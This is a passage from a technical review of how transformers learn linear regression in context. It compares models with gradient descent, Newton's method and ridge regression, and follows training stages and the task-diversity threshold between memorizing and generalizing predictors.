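Least squares is the best possible method when the labels have no noise, so any well-trained model will end up close to it, whatever algorithm the model uses internally. Gradient descent started from zero and the direct formula for least squares also both give the shortest weight vector that fits the examples. Matching predictions are therefore good evidence that training succeeded but weak evidence about which method the model uses.

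Akyürek and colleagues used probes, small auxiliary networks trained to reconstruct a quantity from the model's activations. For inputs with four entries, a probe could recover the sum $\sum y_i x_i$ from about layer 7 and the least-squares estimate of $w$ from about layer 12. Probes did significantly worse at recovering such sums from a control model whose prompts all had the same $w$. The order suggests that the model computes the sum first and then uses it to estimate $w$. But gradient descent, ridge regression and Newton's method all use this sum, so its presence doesn't show which method the model uses.

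Akyürek and colleagues proved that a transformer can compute ridge regression by updating the solution one example at a time, but their construction needs a hidden size that grows with the square of the number of entries in each input. Trained models came close to ridge regression with a hidden size of 16 for inputs with 8 entries and 32 for inputs with 16. These small sizes are evidence against the trained models using this construction.

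Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, compared the intermediate layers as well. They trained the same kind of model as Garg and colleagues, froze it, and fitted a new output step to each layer to obtain that layer's prediction. Then they worked out how many steps of each algorithm produced the most similar errors. One of the algorithms was an iterative form of Newton's method. With $S = \sum x_i x_i^\top$, it repeatedly improves an estimate $M_k$ of the inverse of $S$:

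$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k, \qquad \hat w_k = M_k \sum_i y_i x_i .$$

Rearranging the first equation gives

$$I - M_{k+1}S = (I - M_k S)^2,$$

so each iteration squares the fraction of the error that remains in a given direction. Gradient descent multiplies this fraction by a fixed number. Suppose that 90 percent of the error remains and that each gradient step multiplies it by 0.9. Six more gradient steps leave 48 percent, while six Newton iterations leave about 0.1 percent.

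Newton's method and gradient descent can still pass through the same estimates. If $M_0$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, $k$ Newton iterations give exactly the estimate that gradient descent reaches after $2^k$ steps. Fu and colleagues start from a multiple of $S$ instead, which changes the details but not the general rate. One layer's prediction can therefore resemble both methods equally well, so the useful evidence is how fast the best-matching number of steps changes from layer to layer.

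Between layers 3 and 9, each layer corresponded to about three more Newton iterations. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match the model grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. Fu and colleagues then trained and tested a model on inputs with a hundred times more variance in half of the directions than in the other half. They drew new directions for every prompt, so no fixed preconditioner such as $\Gamma^{-1}$ could correct for the imbalance. The model still performed like 21 Newton iterations, about the same as with even variances, while gradient descent needed 2,000 steps.

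This is strong evidence against the idea that each layer performs one plain gradient step. It is weaker evidence for Newton's method, and Fu and colleagues do not claim that transformers use that method in particular. BFGS, which also uses curvature information, showed the same linear trend. Fu and colleagues also proved that a transformer can perform one Newton iteration per layer, but the trained layers progressed about three times as fast, so they cannot be following this construction. Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024) showed in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* that even two layers of linear attention can carry out a Newton step for inverting a matrix. Because suitable weights exist for both kinds of algorithm, their existence is not a reason to favour one over the other.

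Part of the dispute is over what to call gradient descent. After a GD++ layer transforms the inputs, the next layer's matrix $S$ is a cubic function of the previous one. A stack of such layers therefore reaches high powers of $S$ quickly, like Newton's method and unlike plain gradient descent. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that Vladymyrov and colleagues (2024) found a variant of gradient descent that can imitate iterative Newton and match its speed. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues themselves proposed a multi-layer construction that uses most of its layers to approximate an inverse matrix and then takes a single gradient step.

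Under either description, a deep model corrects for each prompt's covariance. A single layer of linear attention can't do this, so the one-layer theorems can't explain how the correction forms.

### Inputs unlike those in training

Algorithms that agree on familiar prompts may fail differently on unfamiliar ones. In one of several tests of their 12-layer model on unfamiliar prompts, Garg and colleagues gave all the example inputs the same pattern of positive and negative entries and gave the query a different pattern. A method that relies on examples near the query should do badly on this test. The model's error with 40 examples rose only from 0.0006 to 0.004, which is evidence that it fits a linear rule rather than looking up similar cases.

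Rescaling the inputs did more damage:

| Size of the inputs relative to training | Error with 40 examples |
|---|---|
| One third | 0.30 |
| One half | 0.013 |
| Unchanged | 0.0006 |
| Double | 0.043 |
| Triple | 0.58 |

Exact least squares would make no error at any of these scales, so the model does not implement it in general. Gradient descent with a learning rate stored in the weights would make errors, as it does in a single trained layer. But Newton's method with a stored starting value would also make errors, and almost any network might when its activations leave their usual range.

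When Garg and colleagues made the variances of the inputs very uneven, the model matched least squares for up to ten examples, after which its error stopped falling. Gradient descent would show this pattern if it took too few steps to converge in the directions with little variance, but a faster iterative method could also stop too early. Tests with shifted inputs are useful for showing where a textbook algorithm stops describing the model. They don't identify the algorithm the model uses, since a network may approximate one closely on the inputs it has seen and behave differently on others.

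A very small model makes it possible to test for a particular mechanism directly. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, considers examples with a single input number and an intercept. The least-squares prediction for a query $u$ is

$$\hat y(u) = \bar y + \frac{C}{V}(u - \bar x),$$

where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are averages over the examples, $V$ is the variance of the inputs and $C$ is their covariance with the labels. The difficulty for a transformer is the division by $V$, because attention only multiplies and adds. Gradient descent avoids the division by approaching the result in steps.

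Hagiwara's construction uses layer normalization, a standard component that divides a vector by its standard deviation. The second attention layer writes $V$ and $-V$ into two entries of a vector and a very small multiple of $C$ times the centred input into the others. The standard deviation is then almost exactly proportional to $V$, so normalizing the vector divides the small entries by $V$. The construction works with only two layers, two heads and vectors of length four.

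To test whether training finds this solution, Hagiwara trained ten such models from different random starts. The target was the least-squares prediction, and a penalty pushed unneeded input and output weights towards zero. If a model divides by $V$ in this way, the reciprocal of the standard deviation inside its second normalization should correlate strongly with $1/V$ across prompts. The correlation exceeded 0.9 in only two of the ten runs. It was 0.51 in the run with the lowest test error and 0.10 in another accurate run.

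Models with the same architecture, training objective and similar accuracy therefore seem to differ internally. A low correlation rules out this use of layer normalization but doesn't show what the model does instead. It also isn't evidence for gradient descent, which may need more than two layers. Hagiwara leaves a detailed comparison to future work. He considers the experimental evidence that gradient descent emerges through training still unclear. That seems too sceptical about attention-only models, since von Oswald and colleagues compared trained ones with their construction. It seems fair for transformers with normalization and MLPs, which can compute in more ways.

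### The argument for language models

The claim that language models perform gradient descent has a different basis. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, start from the way gradient descent changes a linear layer with weight matrix $W_0$. The total change is a sum of products of an error signal $e_i$ and a training input $x_i$, so for a new input $x$ the layer computes

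$$\Bigl(W_0 + \sum_i e_i x_i^\top\Bigr)x = W_0 x + \sum_i e_i\,(x_i^\top x).$$

The last sum has the form of linear attention, with the error signals as values, the training inputs as keys and $x$ as the query. Dai and colleagues read the equation in the other direction. If one drops the softmax from an attention head, its output with examples in the prompt equals its output without them plus the effect of a weight change

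$$\Delta W = \sum_i (W_V x_i)(W_K x_i)^\top,$$

where $W_V$ and $W_K$ are the head's value and key matrices and the $x_i$ are now the activations at the example tokens. Dai and colleagues call the values $W_V x_i$ "meta-gradients" and describe in-context learning as implicit finetuning, that is, as further training that takes place within the forward pass.

The algebra is correct, but it does not justify the name "gradient". In real training, $e_i$ comes from a loss and depends on the size and direction of the model's mistake, whereas $W_V x_i$ can be any vector. A loss with the required gradient always exists, such as $-\sum_i (W_V x_i)^\top W (W_K x_i)$, but this loss has no minimum and may be unrelated to the task. Von Oswald's construction supports a stronger claim, because its values contain the labels and its step reduces the squared error on the examples.

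Dai and colleagues therefore added experiments with two language models, of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six classification tasks. They compared prompting with up to 32 examples to finetuning on the same examples in the same order. The finetuning took one step per example and changed only the key and value matrices.

Of the answers that finetuning corrected, in-context learning also corrected 86 percent in the smaller model and 89 percent in the larger one. But in-context learning was far more accurate than finetuning overall. On the movie-review task SST2, for example, the smaller model scored 70.5 percent without examples, 73.9 percent after finetuning and 92.7 percent with examples in the prompt. With examples, it averaged 75.5 percent over the six tasks, so a good part of the 86 percent could come from accuracy alone.

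A second measure compared the directions in which the two methods changed the attention output. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.19 in the smaller model and 0.23 in the larger one, compared with nearly 0 for random changes. The overlap is real but modest, and random changes are an easy baseline to beat, since any two changes that move a model towards the same labels are likely to overlap somewhat.

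An untrained model is a better control, because it has learned nothing but the dual form still holds for it. Deutch and colleagues reportedly ran this comparison in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) and found that untrained models scored about as high as trained ones on the similarity measures. If so, the scores can't be evidence of something the model learned in training.

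As Fu and colleagues note, Shen and colleagues (2023) argued more broadly that real language models do not learn in context by gradient descent. Results on small regression models cannot refute that objection, because those models are trained only on regression prompts and have to learn the task from context. Even the comparison with finetuning has a built-in mismatch, which Deutch and colleagues discuss as "layer causality". Finetuning computes gradients backwards from the final loss, while a forward pass has to produce its "meta-gradients" in early layers before later layers have computed anything.

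### An identity and a learned algorithm

Dherin and colleagues (2025) describe an identity that doesn't require dropping the softmax. Let $a(x)$ be the attention output for a query on its own and $a(C,x)$ the output when context $C$ comes before it. The next step in the transformer multiplies this output by the first weight matrix $W$ of an MLP. Define

$$\Delta W = \frac{W\,\bigl(a(C,x) - a(x)\bigr)\,a(x)^\top}{\lVert a(x)\rVert^2}.$$

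Multiplying $\Delta W$ by $a(x)$ cancels the denominator and leaves $W(a(C,x) - a(x))$, so

$$(W + \Delta W)\,a(x) = W\,a(C,x).$$

Removing the context and adding a matrix $\Delta W$ to $W$ gives the MLP the same input as keeping the context. For example, if $W$ is the identity matrix, $a(x) = (1, 0)$ and $a(C,x) = (1, 2)$, then $\Delta W$ has a 2 in its lower left corner and zeros elsewhere. The changed matrix turns $(1, 0)$ into $(1, 2)$, as the context did. The update has rank one, meaning it is the product of a column and a row. If a skip connection carries the attention output around the MLP, a bias must also change.

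The equation holds for any weights, trained or random, and for any prompt, even a nonsensical one, as long as $a(x)$ is not zero. Ordinary gradient descent on a set of examples produces one new weight matrix for all later queries, but the update in this identity depends on the query, so each query generally requires a different matrix.

An identity of this kind does not form during training, because context acts like a rank-one weight update from the first step to the last. The same is true of the dual form that Dai and colleagues use. Training changes the content of the update. The context shifts $a(x)$ in an arbitrary direction in a random model, but in a direction that improves the prediction in a trained one. An account of how in-context learning forms has to explain this change, and one could test it on checkpoints by measuring when the implied update begins to lower the error on held-out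 questions.

Von Oswald's construction requires particular weights, whereas the identity between linear attention and gradient descent holds for any weights. In the construction, the keys must carry the inputs and the values must carry the labels, on a suitable scale, which is not the case in a random layer. A model therefore has to learn this algorithm during training, which can happen gradually, suddenly or not at all. The gradient-descent interpretation thus covers two claims, and evidence for the identity is not evidence that a model has learned the algorithm.

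### Replies and newer tests

Von Oswald and colleagues, who defend the interpretation, address the point about training in their 2023 paper, stressing that the mechanism they propose is "acquired through training, as opposed to being inherent to the model". They moved from regression prompts to sequences in which a transformer predicts every next vector. Their construction requires each token to also contain the previous one, so they predicted that training would create a step that joins neighbouring tokens. After training, a linear probe could recover the previous token almost perfectly from the first layer's output. This result supports a learned mechanism but not gradient descent specifically, because other ways of estimating how one vector leads to the next need the same pairs.

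Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, extended the comparison to classification with a single softmax layer. They showed that such a layer can perform one step of gradient descent on a nonlinear version of the inputs, with a step size that shrinks when many examples lie near the query, and reported that trained models use this solution. The same prediction can also be described as a vote in which each example's label counts for more the closer its input is to the query. As with linear attention, a single step is too simple to distinguish gradient descent from a weighted average. They also measured the similarity between the models and gradient descent at successive points in training, which is needed to explain how in-context learning forms.

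More recently, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared pretrained language models with several algorithms, including gradient-based methods, in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*. They tested 12 open models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on sequences from hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes at random from step to step and determines the probabilities of the visible symbols. Across 75 versions of the task, the models' predictions usually approached the best possible ones as the sequence grew, but no single algorithm matched the models in every version and at every length.

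One of the three classes that remained plausible predicts the next symbol with a linear rule based on the last few symbols. The researchers fitted this rule by gradient descent in two variants and by ridge regression in a third. So even if a model matched this class perfectly, that would not show whether it uses gradient descent to find the rule.

They also intervened on the activations. Early layers contained information that a candidate algorithm would compute, but later processing did not use it, while other representations did affect the predictions. Similarly, recovering $\sum y_i x_i$ or $w$ from a regression transformer, as Akyürek and colleagues did, is only a first step toward showing that the model uses these quantities. One would also have to change them and check that the model's answer changes accordingly.

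## Small transformers followed through training on linear regression

Researchers need checkpoints to see when a model acquired its method or its weaknesses, because comparing the finished model with textbook algorithms doesn't show this. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on in-context linear regression and analysed 190 checkpoints from the run.

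The model has only two layers, four attention heads per layer and 51,717 weights, but it includes the softmax, MLPs and layer normalization that most of the derivations leave out. Each input has four entries and is a separate token from its label, which contains noise with variance 0.125. In each sequence of eight pairs, the model predicts every label from the pairs before it. Each sequence has a newly drawn weight vector $w$, as in the derivations. Hoogland and colleagues trained the model for 500,000 steps and repeated the training with five random seeds.

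### Measuring how much of the network matters

Besides the loss, which measures how well a model predicts, Hoogland and colleagues estimated the local learning coefficient to gauge how much of the network those predictions depend on. The coefficient is low when many directions in weight space leave the loss nearly unchanged. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that covers models in which different weights can give the same predictions.

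To define it, take a minimum of the loss and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ above that minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the volume shrinks roughly as

$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient.

In a model with two weights, if the loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the settings with a loss below $\epsilon$ fill a disc of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Its area is $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. If the loss is just $w_1^2$, the second weight has no effect, and the settings fill a strip of width $2\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Its area is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. Making $\epsilon$ a hundred times smaller removes 99 percent of the disc but only 90 percent of the strip.

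Each weight with a quadratic effect on the loss adds a half to the coefficient $\lambda$, and an unused weight adds nothing. A weight whose effect grows with the fourth power adds a quarter, because the loss is flatter near the minimum. Multiplying the loss by ten makes it steeper but leaves $\lambda$ unchanged, so $\lambda$ does not measure curvature.

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the coefficient for a real network by letting the weights wander at random near a checkpoint and recording how much the loss rose on average. They multiplied this rise by 66.7, so an estimate of 67 means that the loss rose by about 1. Always predicting zero gives a loss of about 4.1 on this task, so the weights moved far enough to make the predictions substantially worse. The coefficient is strictly defined only at a minimum, which a network in the middle of training hasn't reached. The estimates were stable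 anyway, and Hoogland and colleagues say that why this happens is an open problem.

They placed a stage boundary wherever the smoothed curve of the coefficient levelled off. The idea comes from Bayesian statistics, where more data can shift the preferred solution from a simple one to a more accurate but more complex one. Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, so no theorem guarantees that these plateaus separate real stages of learning. The number and position of the plateaus also depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and how flat the curve must be to count as a plateau. The method's advantage is that researchers can use it without knowing in advance which mechanism to look for.

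### Five stages of learning regression

All five seeds gave the same five stages. The numbers below are for the run that Hoogland and colleagues studied in detail.

| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in coefficient | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Predictions approach zero for every prompt |
| 2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | The model starts to use the examples |
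| 3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Large inputs cause more errors; normalization weights shrink |
| 4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Normalization weights shrink in more layers |
| 5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.03 | +3.6 | None found |

Only the boundaries at steps 1,000 and 40,000 are clearly visible in the loss, so stages 3, 4 and 5 look like one long, slow improvement. The boundary at step 320,000 is easy to locate because the coefficient reaches a low point there. At step 126,000 the coefficient only pauses in its fall, so the position of that boundary depends more on the chosen threshold.

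In stage 1, the model learned to ignore the prompt. The average of its squared predictions fell to 0.1, below the variance of the noise. Without examples, zero is the best prediction, because $w$ is as likely to point in one direction as in the opposite one. The derivations skip this stage by starting from very small weights, which make the output almost zero from the beginning. Hoogland and colleagues describe stage 1 only by its behaviour and don't link it to a particular component.

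The ability to learn from the prompt appeared in the first half of stage 2, but it improved unevenly across the prompt. When the model started to benefit from the first four examples, its score for the later examples temporarily got worse. That score stopped improving at about step 23,000, while the benefit from the first four kept growing until the end of training.

The model turns each token into a vector with a small embedding matrix, which at first kept inputs and labels in separate directions. Late in this stage, one of the matrix's five components shrank until it accounted for about 3 percent of the variance in the embedded tokens, compared with roughly 24 percent for each of the others. Inputs and labels therefore came to share almost the same four-dimensional space, whereas von Oswald's construction gives them separate coordinates. In the same period, the attention patterns of some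 heads stopped depending on the content of the prompt. For example, one head attended to the previous token, and others attended to earlier inputs or earlier labels.

In stages 3 and 4, the coefficient fell while predictions on ordinary prompts improved slightly. Many weights in the final layer normalization shrank to zero, so the model's prediction came to depend on only a handful of the 64 dimensions in the residual stream. In stage 4, the shrinkage spread to earlier normalization layers, especially the one before the first attention layer. When a normalization weight is zero, later weights that act on the same dimension lose much of their effect, so the weights can change in more directions without changing the loss. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall in the coefficient. The shrinkage occurred without weight decay, a common penalty that pushes weights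 towards zero. However, the learning rate was still rising until step 250,000, and runs with a different schedule would be needed to show how much these stages depend on it.

### A weakness acquired late

Behaviour did change in stage 3, but only on unusual prompts. Hoogland and colleagues tested every checkpoint on inputs that were larger or smaller than in training. Between steps 1,000 and 4,000, the model's answers on such inputs shrank towards zero, even though it was starting to use the examples on ordinary prompts. By step 23,000, it had recovered on inputs up to about 5.6 times the usual size. Between steps 75,000 and 130,000, it got worse again on inputs more than about 1.8 times the usual size. Performance on unusually large weight vectors $w$ improved throughout training.

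The finished model of Garg and colleagues also did much worse on doubled inputs. In the smaller model of Hoogland and colleagues, part of this weakness appeared later in training, after the model had done better on such inputs. Poor results from a finished model therefore don't rule out that an earlier version could handle them. Comparing the smaller model with least squares and gradient descent could suggest different algorithms at steps 40,000 and 126,000, although its loss on ordinary prompts differs by only 0.07 between those steps.

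In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) tracked the outputs of a larger two-layer model with 2.65 million weights. They gave every checkpoint the same 512 sequences and reduced the predictions to the two directions in which they varied most across checkpoints and runs. With unlimited tasks, the model moved directly towards the predictions of ridge regression and stayed there, which it did not do in some runs with a finite set of tasks. This identifies the model's behaviour at the end of training. But the two directions captured only 27.5 percent of the variation, and all the sequences had inputs of ordinary size, so the path could look direct even if the model gained and lost the ability to handle large inputs along the way.

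### Comparison with the formation of induction heads

Hoogland and colleagues also applied their method to a two-layer language model without MLPs, which has about 3.4 million weights. They trained it for 50,000 steps on roughly 5 billion tokens, again with five seeds. The coefficient also divided this training into five stages.

In the first 900 steps, the model learned which token tends to follow which. By step 6,500 it had started to use token positions and had learned common sequences of three and four tokens. Two first-layer heads then attended more and more to the previous token. Between steps 8,500 and 17,000, two second-layer heads developed prefix matching and the token-loss difference grew. These steps correspond to roughly 0.9 to 1.7 billion training tokens, which overlaps with the window of 1 to 3 billion that Olsson and colleagues gave for small models. Hoogland and colleagues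 found no significant change in the last stage.

The heads that later formed the induction circuit had begun to connect before step 6,500. Hoogland and colleagues measured how strongly one head's query, key or value weights read from the part of the residual stream that another head writes to. This connection grew before the circuit had any measurable effect on the model's outputs or attention patterns.

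Both models first learned the best prediction that uses only the current token, which means using token-pair frequencies for language and answering zero for regression. They learned to use the rest of the prompt later. The language model's components are described in more detail because Olsson and colleagues had already described the finished induction circuit. Hoogland and colleagues could therefore score each head for the role it would later play. The finished regression circuit had no agreed description, so they used general measures, such as how concentrated a head's attention is or how many weights are near zero.

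Not every plateau in the coefficient marks a comparable change in ability. A one-layer language model finished learning token pairs and started to use positions at step 900, as the two-layer model did. But this was the second stage boundary in the one-layer model and the first in the two-layer model, and Hoogland and colleagues did not closely investigate the difference.

### Looking for the parts of a regression circuit

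The timing evidence is good, with many checkpoints, consistent stages across seeds and tests on unusual inputs, but the tracing of components is only partial. The most promising component is a first-layer head that attends from each label to the token before it, which is the matching input. It could join inputs to their labels, as von Oswald's construction requires when the two arrive separately. But the head settled into this pattern near the end of stage 2, after the model had begun to learn from examples, so the finished pattern cannot have caused the ability to appear, though a weaker version of it might have.

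Hoogland and colleagues identified this head by where it attends, which doesn't show that the model's predictions depend on it. The model makes its predictions at the input tokens, where attention remained much more spread out. If attention compares a new input with the earlier ones, it probably does so there, and no one has traced how this part of the computation developed during training.

In a study of induction heads, Singh and colleagues went further and disabled parts of the model at successive checkpoints. They kept the second layer's attention patterns and values fixed and removed the first-layer heads' direct contribution to the output. At the end of training, this lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. Earlier, the same heads had directly helped reduce the loss, so a head's role can change during training.

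The closest equivalent for regression is *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, which follows the weights of a single two-head softmax layer as it learns from prompts with 40 examples. The heads' weights take on opposite signs early in training and keep them. Together the two heads approximate one step of gradient descent, so the study tracks the parts of a circuit whose function is understood. With only one head, the layer instead learns to average the labels, giving more weight to those of similar inputs.

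Researchers have traced deeper circuits on other tasks. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) trains a 24-layer model without MLPs to retrieve information by following a chain of steps. After working out the finished circuit by hand, the study measures the attention along each of its paths at checkpoints 80 training steps apart and records when it passes 0.5. That threshold suits a task in which a head must find one particular token. In regression, attention can be spread over many examples, so a similar study would need to measure what each head computes from them.

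No published study appears to have followed the parts of an identified multi-layer regression circuit in this way, or to have supplied or disabled such parts during training. *How Transformers Utilize Multi-Head Attention in In-Context Learning?* (2024) disables heads in transformers already trained on sparse linear regression, where only some entries of the input matter, and then trains the pruned models further. These models do better than ones with single-head attention, but the pruning happens after the circuit has formed, so it can't show which heads had to form first. A direct test would fix a first-layer head's attention on the previous token from the start of training, as Singh and colleagues did for induction heads, and check whether the model learns to use the examples sooner.

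## Experiments that vary the number of training tasks

Hoogland and colleagues drew a new weight vector for every training sequence, so their model had no fixed set of tasks to memorize. When training reuses a fixed set of weight vectors, a model can learn either to recognize which of them a prompt uses or to estimate any vector from the prompt's examples. Several groups have trained the same transformer many times on different numbers of tasks to find out what determines which one it learns.

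### Two predictors for the same prompt

Before training, the researchers draw $M$ weight vectors, $w^{(1)}, \dots, w^{(M)}$, from a Gaussian distribution. Each training sequence uses one of these vectors, chosen at random, with new inputs and new noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The number $M$ is the task diversity.

Someone who knew all $M$ vectors would estimate $w$ by averaging them, with more weight on the vectors that fit the examples better:

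$$\hat w_{\text{dMMSE}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^M p_i\, w^{(i)}}{\sum_{i=1}^M p_i}, \qquad p_i = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^N \bigl(y_j - w^{(i)\top}x_j\bigr)^2\Bigr).$$

This is the memorizing predictor, known as dMMSE (discrete minimum mean squared error). No predictor has a lower average loss on the training tasks. It uses the prompt, so a model that behaves this way is still learning in context, but it can only combine tasks from training.

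If $w$ can be any vector from the Gaussian distribution, the best predictor is ridge regression, the generalizing predictor:

$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}} = \Bigl(\sum_{j=1}^N x_j x_j^\top + \sigma^2 I\Bigr)^{-1}\sum_{j=1}^N y_j x_j .$$

This formula contains nothing about individual training tasks.

Suppose there are only two training tasks, $w = 1$ and $w = -1$, the noise variance is 0.25, and the prompt contains one pair, $x = 1$ and $y = 0.6$. The prediction from $w = 1$ is off by 0.4, so that task's weight is $\exp(-0.16/0.5) = 0.726$. The prediction from $w = -1$ is off by 1.6, so its weight is $\exp(-2.56/0.5) = 0.006$. The memorizing estimate is $(0.726 - 0.006)/(0.726 + 0.006)$, about 0.98. Ridge regression gives $0.6/(1 + 0.25) = 0.48$.

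If the prompt comes from one of the two training tasks, 0.98 is the much better estimate. But suppose it comes from a new task with $w = 0.5$ and contains ten pairs with $x = 1$ and labels that average 0.5. Ridge regression gives 0.49, while the memorizing estimate is almost 1. Further examples won't bring the memorizing estimate closer to 0.5.

The two predictors are harder to tell apart later in a prompt from a training task, because both find the right $w$ given enough examples. They also become more alike as $M$ increases, because a large sample of Gaussian vectors resembles the Gaussian distribution.

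### Locating the threshold

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on up to $2^{20}$ (about a million) tasks. Each input had 8 entries, each prompt had up to 16 examples, and the noise variance was 0.25. Their main model had 8 layers, with two attention heads per layer and vectors of length 128. They trained it for 500,000 steps of 256 sequences each, or 128 million sequences.

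When trained on up to about $2^6$ tasks, the model matched the memorizing predictor on those tasks and did poorly on new ones. With more tasks, its errors gradually approached those of ridge regression, so there is no natural boundary in these results alone.

To find a threshold, they kept $M$ fixed and raised the batch size to 512 and then 1,024, so that the model saw more data. For $M$ between $2^{10}$ and $2^{14}$, the additional data made the model's predictions less like those of ridge regression. From $2^{15}$ tasks on, it made them more like ridge regression, both on new tasks and on the training tasks. The second result is surprising because each task occurs in more sequences when there is more data, which one would expect to favour memorizing at every $M$. The task-diversity threshold is the value of $M$ at which the effect of more data reverses. It lies between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$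 tasks (16,384 and 32,768) for the main model, and is about $2^{11.5}$ tasks (2,900) for a smaller model with 4 layers and vectors of length 64.

Doubling the number of training steps produced the reversal at the same number of tasks as doubling the batch size. Models that saw the same total number of sequences also ended up behaving the same with batches of 128, 256 or 512. The main model had many opportunities to learn the individual tasks, since even at $2^{15}$ tasks it saw each weight vector in about 3,900 sequences.

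They also tested the model on tasks halfway between two training tasks, with the weight vector rescaled to the average length of the pair. With $2^5$ training tasks, the model did no better on these than the memorizing predictor. With $2^{10}$ it did better than the memorizing predictor but worse than ridge regression, and with $2^{15}$ it matched ridge regression.

### In what sense the result is non-Bayesian

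A Bayesian predictor starts from a prior, a distribution over the tasks it might face, and updates it using the examples. Both predictors above are Bayesian, one with a prior over only the $M$ training tasks and the other with a Gaussian prior. Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021 that in-context learning is Bayesian inference with a prior learned from the pretraining data. Raventós and colleagues found that this account describes their models well at low task diversity.

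Above the threshold, the model is "non-Bayesian" only relative to the tasks in its training data. Those tasks are still a finite list, so a predictor that memorized them would have a lower training loss, yet more training moves the model closer to ridge regression. The model's behaviour still fits a Bayesian description with a different prior, one that includes tasks it has never seen.

A model might also fail to match the memorizing predictor because it can't store thousands of vectors precisely. To test this, Raventós and colleagues replaced each stored vector in the memorizing predictor with a small Gaussian cloud and chose the cloud size that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this blurred version at moderate task diversity. Imprecise storage of this simple kind therefore can't explain its performance, though storage limits may still play a role.

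When Raventós and colleagues drew the training tasks from a Laplace distribution, for which ridge regression is no longer optimal, models above the threshold approached the best predictor for that distribution instead. They seem to learn the shape of the distribution from the list of training tasks drawn from it.

### What moves the threshold

The threshold depends on the model and the training method as well as on the data:

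| Change | Model | Effect on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| More weight decay | Main model | Falls |
| Longer vectors | Main model | None |
| Longer vectors | Smaller model | Rises |
| More layers | Smaller model | Rises |
| Inputs with 8, 16 and 32 entries | Larger 12-layer model | About $2^{14}$, $2^{15}$ and $2^{16}$ |

Weight decay lowered the threshold, but models with more of it also made larger errors. The results on size suggest that a small network needs fewer tasks before it stops memorizing, but that beyond a certain size, lengthening the vectors has no further effect on this number.

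In the experiments on input size, Raventós and colleagues also lengthened the prompts and adjusted the noise to keep the tasks comparable. The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of input entries doubled. The volume of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of entries, so the training tasks cover a shrinking fraction of it. With $2^{20}$ tasks, the memorizing predictor moved further from ridge regression as the inputs got larger, while the transformer stayed close to it. So a transformer above the threshold is not just memorizing so many tasks that any new one must be close to one it has seen.

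### General solutions that don't last

Comparing models only at the end of training misses a reversal that happens earlier. Raventós and colleagues measured how far their smaller model's predictions were from those of ridge regression throughout training. Below the threshold, the distance shrank at first, then grew as the model approached the memorizing predictor. With up to $2^{10}$ tasks, the step at which the model came closest to ridge regression grew roughly as $M^{0.47}$, so quadrupling the number of tasks nearly doubled it. With more than $2^{10}$ tasks, the distance kept falling until the last step, even in runs of 2 million steps.

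The appearance and later loss of a general in-context solution is called transience. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023) called it "forgetting" in *Surprising Deviations from Bayesian View in In-Context Learning*. In their description, a transformer first generalizes to the full distribution of tasks and later fits the training tasks at the expense of the others. They saw this clearly in noisy linear regression, with a model the same size as the main one in Raventós and colleagues' work. With $2^7$ to $2^{11}$ tasks, the loss on new tasks fell until it equalled the loss on training tasks, then rose. With $2^8$ tasks, the model matched ridge regression at step 31,000 and had moved about halfway to the memorizing predictor by step 500,000. With $2^4$ to $2^6$ tasks, the model improved on new tasks for a while but never did as well on them as on the training tasks.

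With $2^{12}$ or more training tasks, the loss on new tasks never rose again. This boundary is lower than the threshold of Raventós and colleagues, who found that models trained on up to $2^{14}$ tasks move away from ridge regression when they get more data. The two findings don't conflict, because a model can match ridge regression closely at the end of a run and still move away from it with further training.

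Carroll and colleagues studied transience with their two-layer model. They trained it for 150,000 steps on between 1 and $2^{15}$ tasks, or on an unlimited number, and saved about 2,200 checkpoints per run. All runs started from the same weights, and each longer list of tasks contained the shorter ones. Every run therefore shared one task, so they could compare all the models on the same familiar prompts.

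The predictions varied most along two directions. The second corresponded to the difference between memorizing and ridge regression, although the analysis used neither predictor. With few tasks, the models' paths led straight to the memorizing predictor. As the number of tasks grew, the paths bent further towards ridge regression before turning back, and with even more tasks, they reached ridge regression and stayed there.

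Such bends need some caution, since this kind of analysis can produce curved paths even from random drift. Carroll and colleagues trust them because the loss on new tasks turned at the same time. The steps at which this loss was lowest show how the turning point moves:

| Training tasks | Step with the lowest loss on new tasks | Behaviour at step 150,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,860 | Memorizing |
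| 32 | 3,180 | Memorizing |
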